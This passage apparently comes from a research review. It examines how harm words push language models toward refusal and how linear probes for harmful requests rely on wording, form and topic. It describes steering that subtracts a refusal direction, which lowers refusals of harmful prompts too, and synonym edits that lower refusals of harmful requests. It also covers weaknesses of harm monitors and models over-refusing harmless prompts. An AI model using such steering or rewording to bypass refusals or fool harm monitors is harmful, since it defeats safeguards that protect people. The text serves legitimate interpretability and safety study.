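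The exact shares should be treated with some caution. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used the same kind of split to separate what a model represents about a word, about its grammatical class and about the combination. They first rescaled every dimension, because a few dimensions of an activation often have far larger values than the others and can dominate squared lengths. When they trained small networks with a standard non-linear step on artificial languages that contained no interaction, the networks still developed a detectable one in 45 per cent of runs. An interaction of 0.23 therefore need not mean that the model has learned something specific to each combination.

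### Testing the direction on new prompts and words

An average always fits the data that produced it, so Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts and the word pairs into four groups each. To test one group of prompts with one group of word pairs, they computed μ from only the other 72 prompts and 18 word pairs. The projection of D onto μ was positive for 95 per cent of these new combinations.

The projection also predicted refusals. Some prompts are easier to tip into refusal, and some words are more alarming, so the team first removed the average effect of each prompt and each word from both the projection and the change in refusals. The rank correlation between what remained was 0.65. If each word added a fixed amount to the model's tendency to refuse, little should remain to correlate except distortions caused by refusal rates being limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. The result suggests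 that a harm word's effect depends on how it fits the request.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the projection's correlation with refusals depends on where in the prompt the activation comes from. At the harm word, 70 to 88 per cent of the squared difference was specific to the word, and the correlation was only about 0.2. At the end of the prompt, the part shared across harm words was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onward.

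A separate direction was computed in the same way for each of the other models. On 136 new prompts, the shift along this direction caused by inserting a harm word correlated with the rise in refusals at 0.32 to 0.77 across models. In every model, the correlation was higher than for at least 997 of 1,000 random directions. Part of the correlation arises because words that change the activation more, in whatever direction, also change refusals more. Controlling for the overall size of the activation change reduced the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.53.

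### Steering with matched controls

The tests so far show only that the shift accompanies refusals. To find out whether it causes them, the team added multiples of μ to the models' activations, or subtracted them, at the last two tokens before the reply. Subtracting 1.5μ on prompts with an inserted harm word reduced refusals by 9 to 28 percentage points, which undid 41 to 92 per cent of the rise the word had caused. Adding 1.5μ on the original prompts, which contained no harm word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Using 0.75μ instead had a smaller effect in the same direction in every model.

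A more exact test on Qwen3.5-4B removed the shared part and nothing else. Subtracting aμ from the version with the harm word and adding aμ to the version with the neutral word changes the difference between them to

(h(harm) − aμ) − (h(neutral) + aμ) = D − 2aμ

Setting a = ½ removes exactly μ, the shared part, from the difference and leaves the prompt part, the word part and the interaction. Refusals fell by 8.0 points in the harm-word version and rose by 8.6 points in the neutral version. Almost all of both changes came from the last token, where the shared part makes up only 0.21 of the squared difference, the prompt part 0.33, the word part 0.16 and the interaction 0.30. A modest part of what the word changes can therefore clearly affect the reply.

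Any large enough change to a model's activations might alter how often it refuses, so steering experiments need a control, usually a random direction of the same length. In the eight models, random directions at right angles to μ changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. This is a weak test, because a model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that directions drawn to match the spread of real activations changed that older model's output more than directions drawn uniformly at random.

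A stricter control matches how much the steering disturbs the model in general. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the next token x before steering, and q(x) the probability afterwards, then

KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and steering changes these to 0.25 and 0.75, the KL is about 0.14. Researchers measure the average KL on unrelated prompts and adjust the strength of the random direction until its average KL matches that of the direction under test.

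Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this comparison is fairer. Let v be a direction, c the dose, and F a matrix that describes how strongly small changes in the activation alter the model's output. For small doses,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first direction needs only half the dose to disturb the output equally. Matching the lengths of the two directions doesn't account for this. When KL is matched, the general disturbance is the same, so any difference in refusals reflects how directly each direction affects refusal.

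Zhang and colleagues had to raise the dose of a random direction by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7 to match the KL of the model's own direction. Even then, the random direction reduced refusals less in every model. It reduced them by 4 points in the smallest model and by at most 3 in the other five models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, it reduced refusals about half as much as the model's own direction did. General disturbance may therefore account for a good part of the steering effect in these two models, although the team used only one KL-matched direction in each, and another could have given a different result.

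Luo and colleagues found something similar for a different behaviour, the tendency of Qwen3-14B to agree with a user's false claims. At equal KL, random directions had on average 26.5 per cent of the effect of the tested direction. But directions with a cosine similarity of just 0.3 to the tested direction had about 73 per cent of its effect, so the gap between it and random directions does not show that it is the only one that matters. In a space of several thousand dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to a right angle to any given direction, so comparing a direction with random ones leaves many similar directions untested.

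Controls can also be too similar to the direction under test. One way to build a control is to flip the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which should break the link between the difference and harm. But a quarter of the controls that Luo and colleagues built this way still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original direction, so we would learn little if that direction failed to beat them. Zhang and colleagues included a KL-matched control with permuted signs on Qwen3.5-4B, and it changed refusals by 2.8 points, compared with 8.3 for μ and −0.5 for a random direction. To interpret the 2.8 points, we would need to know how similar the control still is to μ.

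Directions learned from examples seem to pass these tests fairly generally. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared them with three controls across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal. Directions of equal length test whether any push of that size would have the same effect, directions from shuffled labels test whether the averaging procedure alone produces the effect, and KL-matched directions test for general disturbance. The learned directions did substantially better than all three. However, Raj measured behaviour mainly by the model's choice between two prepared answers, and the effects did not always carry over to the model's freely written replies.

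Measured by the odds of refusal, the direction found by Zhang and colleagues affects justified refusals about as much as mistaken ones. When they subtracted 3μ in Qwen3.5-4B, refusals of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts fell from 88.6 to 67.1 per cent, and refusals of its harmful prompts fell from 98.6 to 94.5 per cent. The odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 4 for both kinds of prompt. The drop in percentage points is larger for the harmless prompts, but that comparison is misleading because the model began so close to 100 per cent on the harmful ones.

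### A score for every word

The team scored 71,583 words by appending each one to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse and averaging the resulting shifts along the direction μ. The words included every whole word with at least three lower-case letters in Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary, as well as the most frequent English words. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, and words for weapons and hacking scored somewhat lower. Two halves of the prompts gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

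The ranking changed considerably when the team used 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.32. "Hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th, and "gun" from the 98th to the 65th. Some words with high scores on ordinary prompts, such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton", had no effect on refusals. The direction therefore reflects something besides alarm, and a word's score depends on the prompts used to measure it.

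Scores from the first set of prompts nevertheless predicted refusals well. For each model, the team drew 40 words from across its ranking and appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Refusal rates were 32 to 71 percentage points higher with the highest-scoring words than with the lowest-scoring ones. Correlations between the scores and the changes in refusals ranged from 0.54 in Llama to 0.96 in the smallest Qwen model. The rankings were only moderately similar across models, but 60 words were in the top 1 per cent for all eight.

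### Replacing words in ordinary prompts

Zhang and colleagues studied words within the request, rather than words appended to it, by taking harmless OR-Bench prompts that are often refused and replacing one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. In one experiment they replaced the word whose deletion most reduced the projection onto the direction, and in another the word the model itself ranked highest. As a control, they replaced a word that had little effect on the projection or a score near zero.

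An AI model wrote the synonyms, which did not always preserve the meaning. The team had two other AI models, one stricter than the other, judge whether each edited prompt was still the same request.

| Word replaced | Fall in refusals across the eight models | Judged to be the same request (stricter, more lenient judge) | Fall where both judges accepted the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by deletion | 3 to 28 points | 61%, 79% | 2 to 16 points |
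| Highest-scoring | 5 to 29 points | 33%, 53% | 5 to 20 points |
| Inert (both controls) | At most 5 points | 81–86%, 95–97% | At most 4 points |

The control is imperfectly matched, because replacing an inert word usually preserved the request's meaning, while replacing the highest-scoring word changed it in about half the cases or more, depending on the judge. Some of the fall in refusals must therefore come from the change in meaning. The last column is the fairer comparison, and the effect there is smaller but still present. No human annotators checked the meanings, and the two judges disagreed on a fifth of the edits.

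Removing the original word mattered more than which synonym replaced it. Replacing the highest-scoring word with a random synonym reduced refusals by 4 to 24 points. Using the lowest-scoring synonym instead reduced them by a further 2 to 8 points, but this additional reduction was statistically significant in only three of the seven models used for confirmation.

Replacing a word with a synonym in harmful prompts reduced refusals by 8 to 23 points across the eight models, or by 1 to 10 points among edits that both judges accepted. Wording therefore somewhat affects justified refusals too, as it would if a model treated alarming words as evidence of harm.

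### Reacting to the word or rereading the request

Zhang and colleagues describe their models as "fearing" certain words, which suggests that a word acts on refusal directly. Their results could also be explained by an indirect effect, where the word changes how the model interprets the request and that interpretation leads to the refusal. For example, the model might interpret a question about cakes that ends in "bomb" as a question about cakes and bombs.

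The model's replies favour this second explanation. When the team appended the ten top-ranked words to 20 ordinary prompts, refusals rose by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words, and 98.6 per cent of the refusals treated the appended word as part of the request. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-4B prompts with an inserted harm word and asked it in a new conversation to name the word that didn't belong. Even on prompts where it could do this reliably, refusals rose by 19 to 33 points. So the model could recognise a stray word when asked to, but seems not to have ignored it when answering. The wording of the replies is only moderate evidence, since a model that refused because of the word alone would still have to give a reason, and the word would be the obvious thing to mention.

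Projecting whole prompts onto the direction gives better evidence, because the result does not depend on what the model writes. In some safe and some unsafe XSTest prompts, "kill" is the word that contributes most to the projection. If the direction only detected the word, both kinds of prompt would have similar values. The team found that the projection separated them with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt has a higher value than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models had therefore taken the context of "kill" into account by the end of the prompt. But they also refuse the unsafe prompts more often, so the direction could be tracking the coming refusal rather than harm.

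For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the team could find no synonym without an association with harm. The word, such as "bomb" or "self-harm", named what made the request harmful, so no edit could remove one and leave the other. Refusal will depend on such a word whether the model reacts to the word or to the harm, so these prompts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The reductions reported for harmful prompts come only from the 64 per cent in which a replacement was possible, so they cannot show how much refusal depends on wording in the rest.

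A word's score can be predicted from its embedding, the list of numbers that the model assigns to a token before it processes any context. Across the 71,583 words, a linear model predicted the scores on ordinary prompts with a correlation of 0.78. This is consistent with a reaction to words, since the embedding contains nothing about the request. It is also consistent with an estimate of harm, since the embedding reflects the word's meaning and a model that estimates harm has to start from the meanings of words. The scores are also averages over 40 prompts, and averaging removes most of what the context contributes. A word's length, frequency and number of tokens predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.46, which is harder to explain if the scores reflect harm.

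Where the shift arises is evidence against the simplest kind of word detector, in which a word carries a fixed "refuse" signal that the model copies to the end of the prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, the representation of the word on its own had almost no relation to the direction, or a negative one, with correlations between −0.35 and 0.04. Nearly all of the shift appeared from layer 18 onwards. The small networks inside the layers contributed 73 per cent of it, and direct attention to the harm word contributed about 1 per cent. The model therefore computes the shift after it has read the word. This could happen because the model first works out what the request means, or because a late step turns a recognised word into a push towards refusal. The team traced these contributions only in this model.

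The evidence is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of words that trigger refusal regardless of context, but it does not show that the direction represents harm. The method extracts whatever the harm words have in common, which includes their tendency to provoke refusals as well as their connection to harm.

### Training a model to refuse a word

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity to words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested a small version of the idea on Llama 3.1 8B before it had any training as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions and on 256 harmful requests paired with replies that explained what was wrong with each request. For each of five versions of the training data, they chose one keyword and added a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", to the replies to the roughly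 51 harmful requests that contained it. They then gave each of the five resulting models 50 harmless questions for every keyword.

| Keyword | Harmless questions answered by the model with stock refusals for this keyword | Average for the four models with stock refusals for other keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

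In every case, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own keyword than the models trained on other keywords did. A stock refusal on about 50 training examples was enough to produce this effect. The gap was largest for "shoot", at 16.5 percentage points, and only 6 points for "money", or three questions out of 50. Kim and Kim compared each model with one trained without stock refusals, which gives a fall of 24 points for "money". Most of that fall cannot be due to the keyword, because the four models trained on other keywords show a fall of 18 points on the same questions.

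The training requests that shared a keyword probably also shared a topic, so the models may have learned to associate refusal with both. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, content mattered more than exact wording. After they trained Llama 2 to refuse, its activations on the harmless parts of its training requests were closer to those on harmless prompts it refused than to those on prompts it answered. Refusal had spread to prompts that the model represented similarly, whether or not they contained the same words.

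## Probes for harmful requests and the controls they need

Zhang and colleagues found their direction by averaging the effects of words they chose. A probe is instead trained on whole requests labelled harmful or harmless, and learns which combination of the numbers in an activation best predicts the label. Even if it predicts the labels of new requests well, it may be detecting something that accompanies harm rather than harm itself.

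To train a linear probe, researchers run each prompt through the model and record the activation x at one layer and position. They give it a label y, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and an offset b. It turns an activation into an estimated probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

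Training adjusts w and b to make the following sum over all prompts as small as possible, usually with an added penalty on large weights:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A harmful prompt adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The language model itself doesn't change.

A probe can fit its training prompts perfectly without learning anything general. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, fitted probes to 450 prompts, each represented by 3,584 activation values. With more values than prompts, a linear probe can nearly always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on prompts left out of training. This is not enough if all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, because the harmful and harmless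 test prompts then differ in the same incidental ways as those used in training.

### What the text alone can predict

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts for each probe. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same two collections. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored above 95 per cent for most pairs of collections. The activations may have contained much more than word counts, but this test could not show it, because word counts alone were nearly enough to separate the collections.

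A text-only baseline of this kind shows how much of a probe's score needs no language model. A common version weights each word in a prompt by how rare it is:

weight = count in the prompt × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

TF-IDF gives more weight to rarer words. In a collection of 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in 900 of them gets a weight of 0.1 per use, and a word that occurs in only 5 gets 5.3. A classifier of the same type as the probe then learns from these weights. Balani and Panda used an even cruder baseline, prompt length alone, and reached an AUC of 0.69 on a popular pairing of harmful and harmless collections. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other, length gave 0.53, close to chance.

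Some baselines take meaning into account. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared probes on 15 language models with classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, much smaller model computes to summarise a text. Both were trained on the same examples and tested on reworded prompts, and the probes did about as well as the embedding classifiers. The activations of a large model therefore gave the probes no advantage over a general-purpose summary of the text. Because embeddings reflect meaning as well as words, this result does not show that the probes rely only on words. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, did worse than TF-IDF in every model.

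A text classifier can also help choose the prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a TF-IDF classifier was worst at telling apart from harmless ones. A probe that separates the remaining prompts from harmless ones must use something the classifier missed. But Zhang and colleagues took the harmful labels from the original collection without checking each prompt, and keeping the hardest cases probably raises the proportion that are mislabelled.

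### Probing a model that has learned nothing

Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, saved during training. For each version, they used the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one as a probe. AUC was already about 0.9 or higher in the earliest versions, including one with essentially random weights, which cannot have had a concept of harm.

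A random network can produce this result because it still gives every word its own vector, and these vectors are almost perpendicular. Suppose an activation is the average of the vectors for ten different words, each of length 1. Its projection onto the vector for "bomb" is about 0.1 if "bomb" is one of the ten words and about 0 if it isn't. A linear probe can therefore detect the word even though the network does not represent its meaning.

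Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. AUC in the earliest versions fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose as training went on. This rise is better evidence than the final score that the model had learned something relevant to harm, because even an untrained network can achieve part of the final score. The curves also had several abrupt jumps that Maruyama and Pace could not explain. Changing the vocabulary left other cues, such as sentence structure, in place. When they compared harmful prompts with innocent versions that had the same structure, the untrained network scored about 0.5 to 0.7.

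### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition every time it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag.

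selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words.

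Applying this to harm takes care, because harm is a property of the whole prompt. If researchers gave each prompt a random label, every probe would score about 50 per cent on new prompts, because nothing in a new prompt could reveal its label. A pure keyword detector with 95 per cent accuracy on harm would then have a selectivity of 45 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion does not hold for the keyword detector, which responds only to words.

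The control labels need to follow the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that might exploit an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe can learn only the average label for each position. For harm probes, researchers could shuffle the labels among prompts that contain the same alarming word.

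In an invented example, 80 of 100 prompts with "kill" are harmful, as are 20 of 100 prompts with "open". A word detector gives every "kill" prompt the same high score and every "open" prompt the same low score. A random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels among prompts that share a word leaves the harmful counts at 80 and 20, so the control AUC is also 0.80 and the selectivity, which is the real AUC minus the control AUC, is zero. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 on the real labels would have a selectivity of 0.15, and that difference must come from something other than which of the two words the prompt contains.

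*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which each word has a single fixed tag rewards pure memorisation and is unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had found to be the most selective scored 74 per cent on a control task, which would have ranked it as the least selective. Even when labels are random, success on a control task may not be due to the probe alone. Maruyama and Pace found a related problem when they computed directions from randomly labelled prompts and tested them on the true labels. The average AUC over 20 attempts was 0.51, as expected, but single attempts in the later versions of Olmo 3 varied widely, so a single random-label control can score well by chance.

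### From "bomb" to "bread"

Wang and colleagues next tested their probes on harmful prompts from new collections. For each of seven models, they trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from one of two other sources. On two new collections containing only harmful prompts, the probes classified between 0 and 43 per cent as harmful. They classified 79 to 95 per cent of the prompts in a new harmless collection as harmless, so they were treating most new prompts as harmless. One likely reason is that the new harmful prompts were mainly commands, like the Alpaca prompts, while the harmful training prompts were mainly questions.

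These figures depend on a fixed threshold. If all scores drop on new data, a probe may flag nothing even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. AUC would distinguish this from a complete failure.

The team tested the role of form more directly by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of the edited prompts as malicious. If they had relied on the word "bomb", they should have classified these prompts as harmless, so in this experiment they were responding to the form of the request and not the trigger word.

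Wang and colleagues' evidence that the probes respond to trigger words is that the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest. These prompts contain words such as "kill", but many are also short questions beginning "How can I", much like the harmful prompts in some collections, so their form may also explain some of the false alarms.

Accuracy recovered when the team paraphrased the bread-like prompts, which supports the explanation based on form. But the probes had also classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources as harmless, so they may have classified the paraphrases as harmless only because they were unfamiliar. To rule this out, the team would need to paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way and check that the probes still flag them.

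A probe can fail all these tests even if the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, one for the form of the request and one for harm. The harmful training prompts are at (4, 1) and the harmless ones at (0, 0). Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from both groups. Here that gives weights of (4, 1) and the score

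4 × form + harm − 8.5

where a positive score means "harmful". If the training data instead includes harmful and harmless prompts in both forms, the best boundary ignores form, and the score is harm − 0.5.

| Request | Activation | Score after the original training | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar form | (4, 1) | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, ordinary form | (0, 0) | −8.5 | −0.5 |
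| "Bomb" changed to "bread" | (4, 0) | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful, new form | (0, 1) | −7.5 | 0.5 |

After the original training, the probe flags the bread question and misses the harmful request in a new form. The activations are identical in both columns, so these errors come from the contrast used to train the probe. Form separated the two groups of training examples more widely than harm did, and nothing in the data penalised the probe for relying on form.

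Wang and colleagues also argue that the models do recognise harm. Three models were right 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time when asked directly whether prompts were safe. This shows that the models can sort the prompts without a probe's training data. But the prompts came from ordinary collections, where words and form reveal which prompts are harmful, so the result does not establish that the models have a concept of harm either. A better test would ask the models the same question about the bread prompts and the safe prompts in XSTest.

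### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

If the training contrast causes the problem, changing it should help. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this with pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. A pair might contrast deploying malicious software with analysing it for an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

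Probes trained on ordinary collections had an AUC of at least 0.996 on a broad test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. Text-only classifiers also lost accuracy. The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, so they detected some difference within a topic. But scores differed more between topics, and a harmless request about a sensitive topic often scored higher than a harmful request about a milder one, so no single threshold worked well. The thresholds from the original data caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones, including 69 out of 70 for one Llama model.

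Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained this information, but the probe had not learned it from the original training contrast. Some of the information may still be lexical, since the harmless requests could share words such as "analyse" or "authorised" that a text classifier would also learn from the same pairs.

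Schwarz's probes rarely flagged XSTest's safe prompts, whereas those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them. Schwarz's probes may have tracked topic, which is usually innocent in XSTest's safe prompts. They may also have tracked form, since the harmful prompts used for training were commands and most of XSTest's prompts are questions. Either way, a low false-alarm rate on XSTest does not show that a probe can handle legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

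How a probe combines tokens can add to the problem. Schwarz took the largest value of each number across all tokens in the prompt, so a single technical term could dominate. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes relying on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when sensitive terms appear in harmless expert text. They reduced these errors by requiring several parts of the text to support the prediction.

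### Holding out prompts that share alarming words

A probe trained on prompts containing "kill" may rely on that word when it is tested. To prevent this, researchers can hold out every prompt that contains a given alarming word and train on the rest. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, came close to this design. He divided XSTest's 450 prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every group had been the test set.

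The probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 in four models. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, and the probe beat it in every group for every model. This is the clearest evidence so far that activations contain information about harm beyond the words of the prompt. However, holding out one type of prompt does not fully separate the words used in training from those used in testing. XSTest has "kill" in both figures of speech and questions about video games, which it treats as different types, so the word remains in training when only one of them is held out.

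Balani and Panda split the same XSTest prompts at random and report a much higher AUC, 0.997 for English. They used a different model and token position, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference, but some of their score probably comes from words shared between training and test prompts.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies a stricter version of the idea to moral judgements. It uses pairs of sentences in which the action stays the same but a mild word changes its moral meaning, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. A probe trained on three kinds of sentence classified a fourth kind, which shared almost none of the changed words, with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the words. On a barely trained version of the model, the probe did no better than chance. A small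 model can therefore represent how words combine into a moral meaning, although these sentences were not requests and the model did not have to refuse anything.

Tsatsos's probes did less well on OR-Bench prompts, which were not in their training data. AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and the advantage over the classifier was only 0.03 for Llama. At a threshold of p = 0.5, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the harmful prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that sound harmful but that OR-Bench labels harmless. Some of those labels are debatable, but the gap between these prompts and ordinary instructions is large, because the probes had learned in part what harmful requests usually sound like.

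Thresholds did not carry over either. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

### What base models add

Tsatsos trained these probes on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. In a chat model, a probe for harm may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse. This is less likely in a base model, which has not been taught to refuse, though earlier work has found signs of refusal in base models too. But the signal that distinguishes XSTest's unsafe prompts evidently does not depend on safety training.

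The same probes also worked on later models built from each base. Tsatsos applied them unchanged to the developers' chat models and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained from the same bases, and AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had meanwhile turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Such a turn costs less than one might expect. If the two groups form round clouds whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

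AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. A probe that is 30 degrees off keeps cos 30° = 87 per cent of this distance, or 1.57, and its AUC is still 0.87. In practice the probes kept slightly more than this in the reasoning models. Directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts, so the training had not singled out harm.

Wang and colleagues found that probes on both base and chat models were nearly perfect on familiar data but caught only 33 to 47 per cent of harmful prompts from a new source, so safety training neither caused nor fixed this weakness.

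### Transfer to other languages

English and Amharic share neither words nor script, so a probe that works in both cannot be relying on English spelling. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In one condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. In the other, both the harmful and harmless prompts came from XSTest. The table gives the probes' AUC on Qwen2.5-7B for selected languages.

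| Language | Harmless prompts are unrelated instructions | Harmless prompts are from XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seems to work in every language when tested with unrelated harmless prompts, but with XSTest it remains accurate in languages common in training data and is close to chance in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern. Poor translation does not fully explain this pattern. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored similarly on an automatic measure of quality, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two.

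Memorisation could also explain the high scores in French and Mandarin. Balani and Panda trained the probe on all 450 English prompts and then tested it on translations of those same prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the label of each English prompt, and if the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, the probe will give both the same label. A cleaner test would use only translations of prompts that were left out of the probe's training.

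Models seem to represent sentences similarly across languages in their middle layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which a probe identified the language of a prompt with 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 1 but only 40 per cent at layer 11, where chance is 17 per cent. At layer 11, harm directions computed separately for English and several Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. This rules out spelling as the basis of the signal, but the signal could still rest on the meanings of single words. The model may represent the Hindi word for "bomb" much as it represents the English one, in which case a signal for that word's meaning would also transfer between the languages.

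### Erasing word information and testing again

Researchers can also try to remove information about alarming words from the activations, instead of choosing prompts that balance the words. They train a probe to predict whether an alarming word is present, project the probe's direction out of every activation, and train a new probe for the word on what remains. They repeat this until no new probe can detect the word. If a probe for harm still works on the edited activations, it must use information other than what was removed.

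The probe for violent words needs its own balanced data. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, this time one for violent vocabulary and one for harm. Harmless prompts average (1, 1) in plain words and (5, 1) in violent ones. The difference is (4, 0), and erasing this direction removes the vocabulary signal without changing the harm signal. If researchers instead compare the plain harmless prompts with violently worded harmful ones, which average (5, 5), the difference is (4, 4), and erasing that direction removes half of both signals. A probe for harm might then do worse even if it had never relied on vocabulary.

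One round of erasure is rarely enough. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 categories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, erased each probe's direction and trained new probes on the result. The new probes were again highly accurate. This may be because harm is represented along several directions, as Shah and colleagues suggest, or because they used only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per category. With so little data in so many dimensions, a new probe can easily find another difference between the two groups. Testing the new probes on prompts from another source would be more informative than erasing the same number of random directions, because removing a few of several thousand dimensions barely changes what a probe can learn.

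### Differences between categories and layers

The accuracy of Shah and colleagues' original probes fell from 90 per cent to 65 per cent on prompts from new sources. Some of the highest-scoring words had no clear link to harm, such as "say", "top" and "stopped" for employment scams.

It is unclear how far the categories share a representation. Shah and colleagues found that one direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation among their 55 probes at nearly every layer. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for violence, drugs and financial crime stayed close together in Olmo 3, while the direction for privacy violations stayed apart. Both teams compared every category with harmless instructions from Alpaca, so the directions may be similar partly because they all capture what distinguishes Alpaca from other prompts. The grouping in Olmo 3 also appeared in the untrained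 network, which suggests it partly reflects vocabulary.

Probe scores within one category also depend on the dataset. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on social media posts about self-harm. The best AUC for each of four small models ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.97 on another. False alarms came mainly from posts that use the vocabulary of a crisis without expressing one, such as mental health campaigns.

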